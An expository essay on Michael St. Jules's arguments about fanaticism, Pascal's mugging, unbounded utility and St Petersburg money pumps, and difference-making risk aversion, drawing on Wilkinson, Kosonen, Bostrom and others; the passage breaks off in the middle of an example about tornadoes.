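# Michael St. Jules on fanaticism, Pascalian reasoning and difference-making risk aversion

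## Fanaticism, Pascal's mugging and why St. Jules writes about them

Michael St. Jules is a researcher on animal welfare and global priorities. Since 2020 he has written about how much a tiny chance of an enormous good should count when we choose what to do, which is a problem in decision theory. One answer is fanaticism, the view that for any sure, finite good and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the sure good. St. Jules resists this answer, mainly in posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and time, and on LessWrong, a related site about reasoning and AI.

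In a Forum profile, St. Jules lists interests in philosophy of mind, moral weights (how much different animals' welfare should count), decision theory, backfire risks and indirect effects on wild animals, and mentions some economic modelling for animal welfare. The research group Rethink Priorities' page on St. Jules lists work on whether brains contain many conscious subsystems and whether farmed fly larvae can displace fishmeal. According to footnotes in a December 2024 essay, St. Jules is suffering-focused, giving special weight to preventing suffering, and a moral antirealist, roughly an ethical subjectivist. So when St. Jules calls a view unattractive, the remark is best read as a considered attitude rather than a claim about moral fact.

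According to St. Jules's LessWrong page, the main texts began in September 2022 with a short post, St. Jules (2022), *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment*. It suggested that maximizing the expectation of a utility function with no upper limit is irrational. A longer post in October 2023 developed this into a case against utilitarianism as people usually apply it, using two impossibility theorems and a money pump (a series of trades that leaves one surely worse off). An essay in December 2024 discussed difference-making risk aversion, which is aversion to the risk that one's own action achieves nothing or does harm.

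St. Jules writes about these problems partly for practical reasons. Effective altruists mostly compare charities by the total welfare each can expect to produce. If that method goes wrong when chances are tiny and stakes vast, estimates that rely on such cases are suspect. Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority or the key one, often relies on them. According to the Forum's topic page *Fanaticism*, some critics think that rejecting fanatical theories might undermine longtermism. Work on insects and other invertebrates, St. Jules's own field, can raise the same problem, because the animals are extremely numerous and the chance that they are sentient may be low.

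### Prospects, expected value and utility

A prospect is a probability distribution over possible outcomes, and choosing under uncertainty means choosing between prospects. A prospect's expected value is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The philosopher Petra Kosonen illustrates this with charities in *Expected Value Fanaticism*. Charity A saves one person for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody, so it saves 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives in expectation. If each life counts equally, B has ten times the expected value of A, although B will very probably achieve nothing. Kosonen then lowers the probability and raises the number of lives proportionally until she reaches Charity Z, which has a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people. Z also saves 10 lives in expectation, so it too has a higher expected value than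 A.

A utility function measures how good outcomes are for use in decisions, and utility need not be proportional to value. A bounded utility function stays within finite upper and lower limits. Suppose that saving n lives has utility n/(n + 1,000), which approaches 1 as n grows but never reaches it. The charities then compare as follows.

| Charity | Chance | Lives saved | Expected lives | Expected utility |
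|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.00100 |
| B | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.00500 |
| C | 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.00091 |
| Z | 10⁻²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 10 | 10⁻²⁶ |

Someone with this function still takes the gamble on B, narrowly declines C, and finds Z almost worthless. A larger prize wouldn't change that, because Z's expected utility can never exceed the probability of winning it.

### Dyson's Wager

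The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) defines fanaticism as the view that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that getting V with probability ε, and 0 otherwise, is better than getting v for certain. Anyone who maximizes expected value must agree, since any V greater than v/ε is enough. The claim is stronger than it looks, because 0 is only a point on a scale and may represent a terrible world or one that already holds billions of happy lives. As Kosonen explains it, even a tiny chance of "Mega Utopia" can be worth giving up a guaranteed Utopia for.

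Wilkinson's main case is Dyson's Wager, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. In it, you have $2,000 to give to one of two charities. One will spend it on malaria bednets, which will certainly prevent one death. The other does speculative research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, such computers could run blissful minds indefinitely. There is a tiny chance that the research will succeed only because of your donation and create infinitely many good lives, or arbitrarily many in the finite version.

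If that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰, any prize above 10¹⁰⁰ lives has a higher expected value than the one life saved for certain. If the bednets would save a billion people, the prize has to exceed 10¹⁰⁹ lives. Wilkinson admits that this is counterintuitive, even to him. He also shows that the problem can arise without adding up welfare across people. A theory that ranks worlds by average welfare faces its own version of Dyson's Wager if a single blissful life can last arbitrarily long.

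### The mugger

Pascal's mugging differs from Dyson's Wager in that someone is trying to get something out of you. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who writes about AI, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Even the much smaller number 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion layers high, yet 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to write. Formal versions of Occam's razor make a hypothesis less probable the longer its shortest description, so the size of a threat can grow far faster than its probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried that although a person would laugh the mugger off, an AI whose code made it reason this way might let the threat override everything else.

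*Pascal's mugging*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), is a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has no weapon. The mugger first offers to bring back double the wallet's contents tomorrow, and then ten times. Pascal refuses both offers because he puts the chance that the mugger would keep the promise at one in a thousand. The mugger raises the offer to two thousand times the contents, but Pascal refuses again because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to keep so large a promise. The mugger then claims magical powers to deliver any finite amount of happiness, so the promise's credibility no longer depends on its size. Pascal gives this one chance in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸). Pascal can therefore expect 100 happy days in return for the one he gives up, and he hands over the wallet.

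The mugger names the prize after hearing the odds and could come back tomorrow, so one may have reason to be the sort of agent who never pays. Dyson's Wager does not offer this defence. In the Forum discussion of Wilkinson's paper, *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, a commenter who is apparently Wilkinson accepts Pascal's original wager in the moral case, but suggests that someone who maximizes expected value could escape the mugging with a richer rule for strategic encounters. He concedes that no concrete proposal exists. Such a rule would still not help with Dyson's Wager, where the possible payoff depends on positronium and not on another agent's strategy.

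### What rejecting fanaticism costs

Most people initially find fanaticism absurd. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable, and cites experiments in which jurors convicted as readily when fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as when the rate was 1 in 1,000,000. This weakens the intuition but doesn't overturn it, because people who misjudge a 1% chance may still be right about a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

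Wilkinson takes the first argument for fanaticism from Nicholas Beckstead. Saving 10¹⁰ people with probability 0.999999 seems better than saving one for certain. Saving vastly more people at a slightly lower probability seems better again, and the same step can be repeated many times. If each step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than saving one person for certain, however unlikely it is to succeed. In Kosonen's version, a devil offers a dying person ten times as many remaining years of happy life for each 0.1% cut in the chance of getting them. After some 50,000 trades, the chance of surviving is below one in 10²¹. This version could as easily persuade someone that one of the steps was a mistake, and Wilkinson grants that a reader may reject a step with few further drawbacks.

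The objection about scale is harder to dismiss. If one gamble is better than another, it should arguably remain better when every value in both is multiplied by the same factor. The bounded function above violates this principle. It ranks a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people above saving one person for certain, but if both numbers are multiplied by a thousand, it ranks saving 1,000 people for certain (utility 0.5) above a 1% chance of saving a million (just under 0.01). Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either accept reversals of this kind or let imperceptible differences in probability outweigh astronomical differences in value.

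A stronger case for fanaticism starts from two further principles. The first, stochastic dominance, requires us to prefer one prospect to another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. Suppose ticket A pays $10 only if a coin lands heads, and ticket B pays $11 only if it lands tails. B is better, because both tickets give an even chance of at least $10 and only B gives any chance of $11. This holds even though someone with B will wish for A if the coin lands heads. Almost everyone accepts this principle, but it does not settle Dyson's Wager by itself, since the bednets are more likely to save one life and only the research can bring about more.

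Separability is the principle that things a choice doesn't affect should not change which option is better. The best-known argument for it is the Egyptology objection, which people usually credit to Derek Parfit, although Jeff McMahan published it earlier, in 1981. If we should raise the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, then whether to have a child depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, so research in Egyptology is relevant to the decision. Bounded utility has the same problem. If we apply the function above to all lives ever saved, and someone saved a million people long ago, then charity C, which narrowly lost to A, is now worth nearly ten times as much as A.

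Together the two principles imply fanaticism. Kosonen gives a general proof, and the Forum essay *Why I'm a fanatic* gives a version with a hundred-sided die. An example with an ordinary six-sided die shows how it works. The safe option creates one happy life whatever the roll. The risky option creates ten if the die shows 1, and none otherwise. Whichever option you choose, Martians far away will create one fewer happy life than the number rolled.

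| Roll | Martian lives | Total with the safe option | Total with the risky option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The safe totals run from 1 to 6, each equally likely. The risky totals are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10, so the risky option dominates. If the Martians should make no difference to the choice, the risky option is also better without them. The same argument works for a die with a billion sides and a prize above a billion lives, and for a die with 10¹⁰⁰ sides.

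Wilkinson gets a similar result when the distant events are unconnected to the gamble, provided one's uncertainty about them is spread widely enough. He adds that someone who rejects fanaticism may have to take the risky option while unsure what happened in the ancient Indus Valley, even though they know that years of excavation would remove the reason to take it, whatever the excavation found. He finds this more absurd than fanaticism. This is the best of his arguments, and it needs less than separability. Besides stochastic dominance, it assumes only that a known, fixed background should not change the ranking, and that an option cannot be better now if, whatever one learned, it would not be better. Kosonen calls this last principle Negative Reflection, and objects that it and stochastic dominance together also imply that fanaticism is false. The argument with the die has a different weakness,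 which is that separability clashes with stochastic dominance in its general form, where it covers prospects with infinitely many outcomes.

### The ways out

Economists often favour bounding utility as the remedy, and St. Jules called it "safer and cleaner" in 2022. It has the problems just described with scale and ancient Egypt. When a commenter in the Forum discussion proposed a bounded function of total welfare, someone, apparently Wilkinson again, replied, "So much the worse for that utility function, I reckon."

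Another remedy is to ignore tiny probabilities, as the naturalist Buffon proposed in the eighteenth century. Nicholas Smith has defended a version of this, arguing that no real decision-maker can be perfectly precise, so if we may ignore outcomes of probability zero, we must be allowed a small margin above zero. Wilkinson replies that the new threshold would need its own margin, and so would the next, until we were allowed to ignore everything. Bradley Monton argues instead that we live only once, so long shots never average out. Wilkinson answers that in ethics many agents are taking gambles, and their results can average out across the world. At odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰ that takes an enormous number of agents, but Wilkinson suggests that the world plausibly contains infinitely many.

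Another option is to evaluate only the difference one makes rather than the whole world. The commenter in the Forum discussion suggested subtracting the value of business as usual and applying a bounded function to the result. Ancient Egypt then cancels out, since it appears on both sides of the subtraction. The usual objection is that this makes morality too much about the agent. The commenter replied that the demand to ignore ancient Egypt may also be about the agent, because its most plausible form is "What I can't affect shouldn't change what I should do".

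## The case against unbounded utility

Anyone who maximizes the expected value of an unbounded utility function has to accept fanaticism. In an October 2023 post, St. Jules argued that, even worse, they will knowingly take a sure loss in some situations. The post was first called *Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining*, but St. Jules later gave it a less provocative title, *Arguments for utilitarianism are impossibility arguments under unbounded prospects*. St. Jules uses "utilitarianism" to mean almost any view that counts everyone equally and adds up their welfare, at least when the population is finite and nothing is uncertain.

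### Why no finite limit is certain

The argument starts from the premise that we cannot be certain of any finite limit on the good or harm we do. For any proposed maximum, K, St. Jules asks whether there isn't some chance, however tiny, that the effects last one second longer than K allows. He also appeals to Cromwell's rule, the advice never to be completely certain of anything except perhaps logical truths, and to models of physics in which universes give rise to further universes. Every possible outcome in this argument has finite value, but there is no largest one.

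That alone doesn't make the expected value infinite. A commenter under the post pointed out that a civilization with a one in a thousand chance of ending each year could last any number of years, yet its expected lifespan is only a thousand. St. Jules replies that even a small doubt about such a model can make the expectation infinite. Suppose you are nearly sure of the thousand-year model but give one chance in a trillion to another model, on which the expected lifespan is infinite. A trillionth of infinity is still infinite, so your overall expectation is infinite. The same happens if you only think you might one day take the other model seriously.

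This is hard to escape once you accept Cromwell's rule, but it depends heavily on that rule. In the comments on the 2022 post *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment*, the user tailcalled objected that the standard axioms of decision theory require preferences even about physically impossible options. St. Jules withdrew a description of those axioms as "fairly weak", and replied that "physically impossible" usually means very improbable. St. Jules also thought it basically acceptable to ignore such possibilities, though hard to justify on principle. Someone whose expectations are all finite breaks no rule of probability, though they can be accused of dogmatism.

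### The St Petersburg prospect

The standard example of a prospect with finite outcomes but infinite expected value is a coin game. In the version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2ⁿ, where n is the number of flips. The chance of needing exactly n flips is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible n adds $2ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ = $1 to the expected winnings, which are therefore infinite. Yet the player has a 511 in 512 chance of winning less than $1,000.

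St. Jules shows that every utility function with no upper limit allows a game like this. The first outcome has positive utility, each later outcome is at least twice as good as the one before, and the nth outcome has probability 1/2ⁿ. Each outcome adds at least half the utility of the first to the expected utility, which is therefore again infinite. Diminishing returns don't prevent this unless they keep utility below some limit. If utility grows with the logarithm of money, for instance, prizes of 2 to the power 2ⁿ dollars still give the game infinite expected utility.

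Refusing to treat infinity as a number doesn't help either. If we treat dollars as utility and the casino caps the prize at $2^N, the game has an expected value of exactly N + 1. The uncapped game never pays less than the capped one and sometimes pays more, so it is better. Since N can be as large as we like, the uncapped game is better than any prospect with a finite expected value, including every prize it could pay.

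### The genie's two offers

St. Jules adapts the money pump from the philosophers Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs. You hold a St Petersburg prospect, A, which might be the length of your life. An honest genie offers to tell you how A will turn out, and will pester you until you either listen or pay $50. Listening seems harmless, so you listen, and the answer is some finite amount. The genie then offers to swap that amount for B, an independent draw from the same distribution, for $100. B minus $100 still has infinite expected value, so you pay, whatever the answer was.

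Now suppose you foresee all this. If you listen to the genie, you will end up with B minus $100. Since A and B have the same distribution, that is worse than A minus $50, so you pay the genie $50 to go away.

| Plan | What you end up with |
|---|---|
| Listen, then keep A | A |
| Pay the genie to leave | A − $50 |
| Listen, then redraw | B − $100 |

Listening and keeping A leaves you $50 richer than paying the genie to leave, whatever happens. But you can't rely on yourself to keep A, because once you hear the answer you will want to redraw. So you either pay $50 to avoid true and harmless information, or listen and then act against your own preferences.

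Decision theorists use pumps of this kind to defend the sure-thing principle, which holds that if an option is at least as good whether or not some event happens, it is at least as good overall. Unbounded utility respects this principle when there are finitely many possibilities, but not when there are infinitely many. B looks better than A given every possible result of A, and A looks better than B given every possible result of B, but they can't each be better than the other. Russell and Isaacs argue that the reasons for accepting the finite principle apply equally to the infinite one, and St. Jules's first argument depends on this claim.

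*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a LessWrong post, outlines a related proof by Vann McGee that agents with unbounded utility are vulnerable to Dutch books, sets of bets that together guarantee a loss. McGee's argument may need an arbitrarily long series of choices, whereas the genie needs only two.

One commenter objected that nobody could take in the genie's answer, because the outcomes that make the expected value infinite are eventually too large for any given brain to represent. St. Jules put the probability that arbitrarily large brains are possible below 1%, and the probability that the universe is infinite above 80%. The proposed repair is a genie who only sometimes succeeds in telling you. If A still has infinite expected value in the cases where the genie succeeds, the dilemma still arises. This preserves the logic but makes the story even stranger, and St. Jules had already granted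 in the post that realistic versions are hard to imagine.

Another commenter thought the fault lay in your beliefs, because you know you will come to rate B above A but don't yet, which would be a mistake even if no one offered you a trade. But your beliefs about the coin are ordinary. Someone with the same beliefs and a bounded utility function wouldn't face the conflict, so how unbounded utility values the outcomes must be part of the cause. Kosonen's objection to Wilkinson's best argument rests on the same conflict. By stochastic dominance, a St Petersburg prospect is better than a copy whose outcomes are each worth one unit less, but once you learn the result of the better prospect, you will prefer an independent draw of the worse one.

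### Precommitment

In the 2022 post, St. Jules had wondered whether the right lesson was only that people should sometimes bind themselves in advance. The analogy is to Parfit's hitchhiker, a stranded traveller whom a driver will take to town only if the driver can tell that the traveller will pay on arrival. Once in town, the traveller would rather keep the money, and so can get the lift only by committing to pay beforehand rather than deciding afresh at each step. Perhaps the holder of A should likewise commit to keeping it. *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment* states, "Having to make precommitments shouldn't be decisive against a decision theory."

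St. Jules still preferred bounded utility, because precommitments are messy and risky and might not solve the other problems of unbounded utility. The 2023 post is firmer and treats keeping A as irrational, because after hearing the answer you would be choosing the option you then regard as worse. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay has little reason to accept that verdict, so the doubt from 2022 still weakens the money pump argument to some extent. It doesn't affect the two theorems in the rest of the post, because they don't involve a sequence of choices.

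### Two theorems about impartial views

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave a famous argument for utilitarianism. He assumed that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, that society's preferences do too, and that society never ranks a prospect below one that is no better for anyone. He proved that, for a fixed population, society must then maximize the expected value of a weighted sum of individual utilities. Later proofs use weaker axioms. St. Jules points out that such proofs rely on principles that cause problems once St Petersburg prospects are allowed.

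Impartiality means that only the number of people at each level of welfare matters, not who or where they are. Anteriority means that two prospects are equally good if they give each person the same chances of each level of welfare. Suppose a coin flip determines the welfare of two people. In one arrangement, they either both flourish or both suffer. In the other, one flourishes and the other suffers, and the coin decides which. Each person has an even chance of flourishing under both arrangements, so anteriority implies that the arrangements are equally good.

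Zachary Goodsell proved in 2021 that no view can satisfy stochastic dominance, impartiality and anteriority together. The proof uses prospects in which everyone has the same welfare but the size of the population follows a St Petersburg pattern, and it applies anteriority across populations of different sizes. It also assumes that, for at least one population of equally well-off people, adding two more like them makes things better or worse. This assumption is weak, because if everyone's life is hellish, two more hellish lives surely make things worse.

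Russell proved in 2023 that stochastic dominance and separability also conflict with compensation, the principle that a large enough gain far away can always make up for a loss nearby, and vice versa. Impartial views satisfy compensation because, on those views, it doesn't matter where people live. To see how the conflict arises, suppose someone flips a coin until it lands heads, on flip n. Under the even plan, a nearby galaxy and a distant one each get 2ⁿ happy lives. Under the uneven plan, a second coin flip determines which galaxy gets a single happy life, and the other gets the rest of the same total.

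| Flips | Even plan (near + far) | Uneven plan, second coin heads | Uneven plan, second coin tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 2 | 1 + 3 | 3 + 1 |
| 2 | 4 + 4 | 1 + 7 | 7 + 1 |
| 3 | 8 + 8 | 1 + 15 | 15 + 1 |

In the nearby galaxy, the uneven plan produces 1 life with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4, 7 with probability 1/8, and so on. The even plan produces 2, 4, 8 and so on with the same probabilities, so it is better for that galaxy. It is better for the distant galaxy for the same reason. By separability, moving one galaxy from the even plan to the uneven plan makes things worse, and moving the other makes them worse again. But the two plans produce the same total in every case, so they must be equally good on an impartial view.

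These results weaken the case for utilitarianism because much of that case rests on separability or anteriority. The Egyptology objection, which Wilkinson uses against opponents of fanaticism, doesn't depend on whether a prospect has finitely many outcomes, so if it succeeds, it seems to support separability in full. Anyone impartial must then give up stochastic dominance, which almost nobody wants to do, so the objection must be weaker than it looked. That doesn't make average utilitarianism or any other rival more likely to be true, and St. Jules doesn't suggest that it does.

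A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining* suggested adopting a bounded utility function, which would be rational and not self-undermining. This avoids the money pump, but a bounded function of total welfare violates separability, so its supporters can no longer use separability to argue for the view.

### Replies

The most natural reply is that infinity causes trouble everywhere, so we should apply these principles only to prospects with finitely many outcomes. Unbounded utility satisfies the finite versions. The Forum essay *Why I'm a fanatic* gives this reply and attributes the trouble to the mathematics. St. Jules thinks this is a bad argument. Satan's apple, a puzzle in which someone faces infinitely many choices about whether to eat another slice, is a problem for nearly everyone. But the genie case involves only two choices, and bounded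 utility can handle infinitely many possible outcomes. A commenter on the essay similarly argued that exceptions for infinite cases also weaken the arguments for fanaticism, which would no longer hold in general. A defender of fanaticism can answer that many sound rules of arithmetic fail for infinite sums. But they then need a reason to trust the finite principles other than arguments that would also support the infinite versions.

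St. Jules has more sympathy for people who just accept the odd behaviour. The genie is far-fetched, and avoiding every hypothetical money pump may not be worth giving up a principle one believes in. "I'd rather hypothetically lose than definitely lose," St. Jules writes. But everyone else can use the same defence. If utilitarians may ignore irrational behaviour in improbable situations, money pumps can't force anyone to maximize expected utility.

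Utilitarians can also keep weaker versions of their principles, limited to certain outcomes or to finite prospects, which seems their best reply. In the galaxy example, total utilitarianism can treat the options as tied where separability required a strict preference. A bounded function can go further and reverse the ranking, as it did with charities A and C. St. Jules agrees that satisfying more of a plausible principle counts in a view's favour, even if the view can't satisfy all of it.

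Finally, rejecting anteriority also weakens the case for other views, because it leaves less reason to believe that we should make someone better off whenever this makes nobody worse off. Hardly anyone wants to give up that principle. St. Jules answers that people who care about how the worst off end up have an independent reason to reject anteriority while keeping the principle when outcomes are certain. Someone who dislikes inequality, for example, may prefer that the two people with the coin share the same fate. Utilitarianism therefore loses more support than these views do, though it also had more to begin with.

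Vasco Grilo, a Forum commenter who endorses maximizing expected total welfare, disputed the opening premise instead. Grilo argued that total welfare may have no limit, but the difference between two options does. On this view, we have no evidence that either option makes outcomes beyond some enormous size more likely than the other, so their probabilities are exactly equal and cancel. The reply in the thread was that reducing extinction risk could have effects with no known limit if we can't be certain of a limit on how long our descendants could last. In an exchange that appears in *All of Richard Y Chappell's Comments + Replies*, Grilo makes the milder claim that the effect of reducing extinction risk on the probabilities of different futures quickly decays towards zero. This claim is easier to believe, but it leaves room for the argument that a small doubt is enough. Only exact cancellation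 rules out that argument, and it requires a kind of certainty that St. Jules thinks we can't have.

### How a bound stops the genie and the mugger

Under the bounded function from the charity example, n/(n + 1,000), a St Petersburg prospect that saves 2ⁿ lives with probability 1/2ⁿ has an expected utility of about 0.0095, the same as saving between nine and ten people for certain. If the genie reports 2, 4 or 8 lives, you will redraw for a small enough fee. If the genie reports 16 or more (a one in eight chance), you will keep what you have. The information helps you choose, so you have no reason to pay to avoid it. The pump works only if a prospect is better than every one of its own outcomes, which is impossible with a bounded function.

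The bound also limits what a mugger can offer. If the same function applies to the happy days in Bostrom's dialogue, the day Pascal would give up is worth about 0.001, while no promise at odds of one in 10¹⁶ can be worth more than 10⁻¹⁶. A floor on utility limits threats in the same way. In the comments on *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment*, tailcalled imagined that a trickster god might have planted your cup of coffee and would torture an unimaginable number of people if you drank it. At odds of one in 10^1,000,000, someone with unbounded utility proportional to the number of victims should leave the coffee alone, but someone whose utility has a floor can drink it.

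How much protection this gives depends on the function. If we replace 1,000 with some other number k, no prize with a probability below 1/(k + 1) can outweigh saving one life for certain. Setting k to 1,000 rules out many gambles that sensible people would take, but if k is 10²⁰, Pascal would still pay the mugger.

### Letting severe suffering come first

St. Jules had been using bounded functions for a different purpose since 2020. Some people think that no amount of mild pleasure could make up for one case of extreme suffering. If they give suffering absolute priority, they become fanatical in a new way, because the slightest chance of preventing one case outweighs everything else. In notes from February and July 2020 in *MichaelStJules's Quick takes*, a thread begun in 2019, St. Jules proposed a way to keep the priority without the fanaticism. One version scores an outcome as

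score = s(W) + G − S

where W is total welfare, G is the number of individuals whose welfare reaches some high threshold, and S is the number whose suffering reaches a severe one. The function s squashes total welfare into a range no wider than 1. Preventing one case of severe suffering for certain adds 1 to the score, at least as much as any improvement in s(W). But a 10% chance of preventing it adds only 0.1, and a large gain in ordinary welfare can outweigh that. St. Jules suggested a similar device for an AI's reward function, so that passing a check by law enforcement would outrank the AI's ordinary goal.

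The squashing applies only to the lesser term. G and S are unbounded, so a prospect that lifts 2ⁿ individuals above the high threshold with probability 1/2ⁿ, for each positive integer n, has an infinite expected score, and the problem with the genie recurs.

St. Jules pointed out another weakness in the February note. As the number of individuals grows, the squashed term may become harder to change, so the view may come close to fanaticism anyway. Suppose s(W) is W/(W + 1,000) and total welfare is already a billion. Another 1,000 units of welfare then raise the score by about 10⁻¹², which counts for no more than a one in a trillion chance of preventing a single case of severe suffering.

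## Caring about the difference one makes

A ceiling on total value stops the genie and the mugger, but it makes choices depend on lives that nobody can affect. In the Forum discussion of Wilkinson's paper, a commenter illustrated this with the arctangent, a function that rises steeply around zero and levels off near −1.571 and 1.571. The commenter was almost certainly St. Jules, who later discussed the same proposal using the same function. The comment history of Wilkinson's Forum account, HaydenW, confirms that he wrote the replies.

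Suppose your utility is the arctangent of total welfare, and you can choose between a sure gain of π/2 units (about 1.57) and an even chance of an infinite gain. The expected utilities depend on how much welfare already exists.

| Background welfare | Sure gain | Even chance of infinite gain |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −1.453 | 0.050 |
| 0 | 1.004 | 0.785 |
| 10 | 1.485 | 1.521 |

The original comment miscalculated and treated the options as tied at zero, but its point still holds. With a background of 10, utility is already 1.471, only 0.100 below its upper bound. The sure gain adds less than a seventh of that remaining amount, while the gamble adds half of it in expectation.

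Wilkinson answered that if the background consists of events in ancient India or distant space, we should cancel it from both sides of the comparison. St. Jules replied that this would force anyone who maximizes the expectation of some function of total welfare to be risk-neutral. That is nearly right, but exponential functions such as 1 − e^(−x) also give the same ranking whatever fixed amount one adds to every outcome. These functions have no floor, so a tiny chance of a vast enough loss outweighs everything else. No function with both a floor and a ceiling has this property of giving the same ranking whatever one adds.

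St. Jules avoided this problem by bounding only the difference from business as usual. The sure gain then scores 1.004 and the gamble 0.785, regardless of the background. But this approach can violate stochastic dominance. In the earlier example with the die and the Martians, the sure life scores 0.785 and the one in six chance of ten lives scores 0.245, so the safe option ranks higher even though the risky one stochastically dominates it.

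A Forum comment, apparently also by St. Jules, on Kosonen's *Introduction to Expected Value Fanaticism* (2025) turns the proposal into a procedure. One first ignores whatever one's options leave unaffected, then applies some non-fanatical method to the remaining differences. The commenter admits that this violates stochastic dominance and may look ad hoc, but still gives the approach "a decent amount of weight" because it fits other intuitions so well, and reserves some weight for fanatical views.

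### The case for difference-making risk aversion

Someone who is risk averse about money prefers a sure $50 to an even chance of $100. Difference-making risk aversion is the same attitude towards the good one does. In its standard form, one fixes a default option D, usually doing nothing, and chooses the option A that maximizes

E[u(A − D)]

Here A and D are the values of the world under each option, and one subtracts them separately in each possible state. The function u is increasing and concave, so an extra unit never counts for more when one is already doing better. A simple version counts gains at face value and losses double.

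*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a donor, Mustafa, choosing between two health charities. He thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. Giving everything to the slightly better one maximizes the expected good. Splitting the money cuts the chance of achieving nothing to perhaps 25%, and many real donors seem to split for this reason. This makes sense only if they care about risk to their own contribution, since aversion to risk in how well the world goes overall wouldn't give them a similar reason to split.

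Hayley Clatterbuck, who examined the view for Rethink Priorities, has given its fullest defence. Part of the defence is practical. We can roughly estimate what a donation adds to the world, but we have no idea how much value the world will contain afterwards. So we may do best by making likely improvements where we can see them, much as people may do more good overall by looking after their own families. Clatterbuck doubts that this strategy works very often, and thinks a persuasive case would have to show that making a difference matters in itself.

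The best example for that claim is Jane, a philanthropist who moves millions from child malnutrition to conditions on insect farms, although she thinks there is only a 1% chance that the insects are sentient. She is 99% sure that the money will achieve nothing. People who object to this aren't worried about their own record, or about whether Jane's life has meaning, so their attitude is not just vanity. It is less clear that they are using the standard view, which compares each action with doing nothing. They complain that Jane could have helped the children, so they are comparing the two actions with each other.

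Clatterbuck's other suggestions are weaker. One is that being the actual cause of good results matters, just as we blame a drunk driver who kills someone more than an equally drunk one who gets home safely. But Greaves and colleagues describe a case in which Jacinta jumps into a pond to save a child before Abdullah, the better rescuer, can do so, because she wants to be the one who saves the child. Her choice is hardly admirable, and Clatterbuck concedes that such cases are very difficult for the suggestion. Another suggestion is that improvement may be valuable in itself, since a life that starts badly and ends well seems better than one with the same total happiness that starts well and ends badly. But improvement is a change over time, whereas difference-making compares the world with what would have happened otherwise.

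### The objection from benevolence

Greaves and colleagues argue that a purely benevolent person wants the world to be better, and that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with this desire. In their main example, a fair coin determines how good the world will be. In the version below, their adjustable bonus is set at 5.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
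| B | 10 | 25 |

A and B each give a half chance of 10, but the other half of the time B gives 25 and A gives only 20, so B stochastically dominates A. But compared with doing nothing, A adds 10 whichever way the coin lands, while B adds nothing on heads and 25 on tails. If u is the square root, A scores 3.16 and B scores 2.5, so the risk-averse agent chooses A. A's only advantage is that its good result comes when the world would have been fairly good anyway, and it is hard to see why someone who cares about the world should want that.

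Their second example involves two people, Rio and Renzo. Each can either save two lives for certain, which also causes some smaller harm, or take a gamble that saves either four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one of them will succeed. Suppose the harm is as bad as losing 0.9 of a life, and u is again the square root. The safe option scores about 1.05 and the gamble scores 1, so both choose the safe option. Together they achieve the equivalent of saving 2.2 lives, whereas they would certainly have saved four if both had gambled.

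The paper concludes only that such preferences can't be expressions of benevolence, not that they are immoral, so someone could still value making a difference for other reasons. Clatterbuck suggests using difference-making risk aversion only where it doesn't lead to dominated choices, for instance where the background is independent of what one does. But this restriction fails when one is unsure enough about the background, as in Wilkinson's Indus Valley case.

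In a comment on Clatterbuck's essay, St. Jules drew the opposite lesson from this. If stochastic dominance and a wide background together lead total utilitarians towards fanaticism, someone who finds that objectionable could reject stochastic dominance and keep the weaker rule of statewise dominance, which favours an option only if it is at least as good in every state and better in some. This position is consistent, and standard difference-making risk aversion satisfies the weaker rule for a single agent. Rio and Renzo are a harder case, because their joint result is worse in every state than the result they passed up.

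### St. Jules's objections

Despite this sympathy, St. Jules argues in the December 2024 essay that the standard view is very unattractive for consequentialists, who judge actions only by their consequences. If the default is doing nothing, the view treats acts and omissions differently even when their consequences are the same. If the default is the status quo, it is unclear why an impartial person should treat it as special. St. Jules suspects that the motive is to keep one's hands clean. He grants that a strong aversion to doing harm may have good effects in practice, since consequentialists can underrate cooperation and social norms, and he cites a recent large financial fraud. But such effects are a reason to adopt the aversion as a useful habit, and they don't make the view correct.

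This objection has little force against people who already think doing harm is worse than allowing it, but the next one should trouble them too. Almost any action could backfire, and its butterfly effects can change when and where tornadoes strike. Suppose you can act (A) or do nothing (D), and each leads to a tornado in one of two equally likely states. The outcome has value 0 if there is a tornado and 1 if there isn't.

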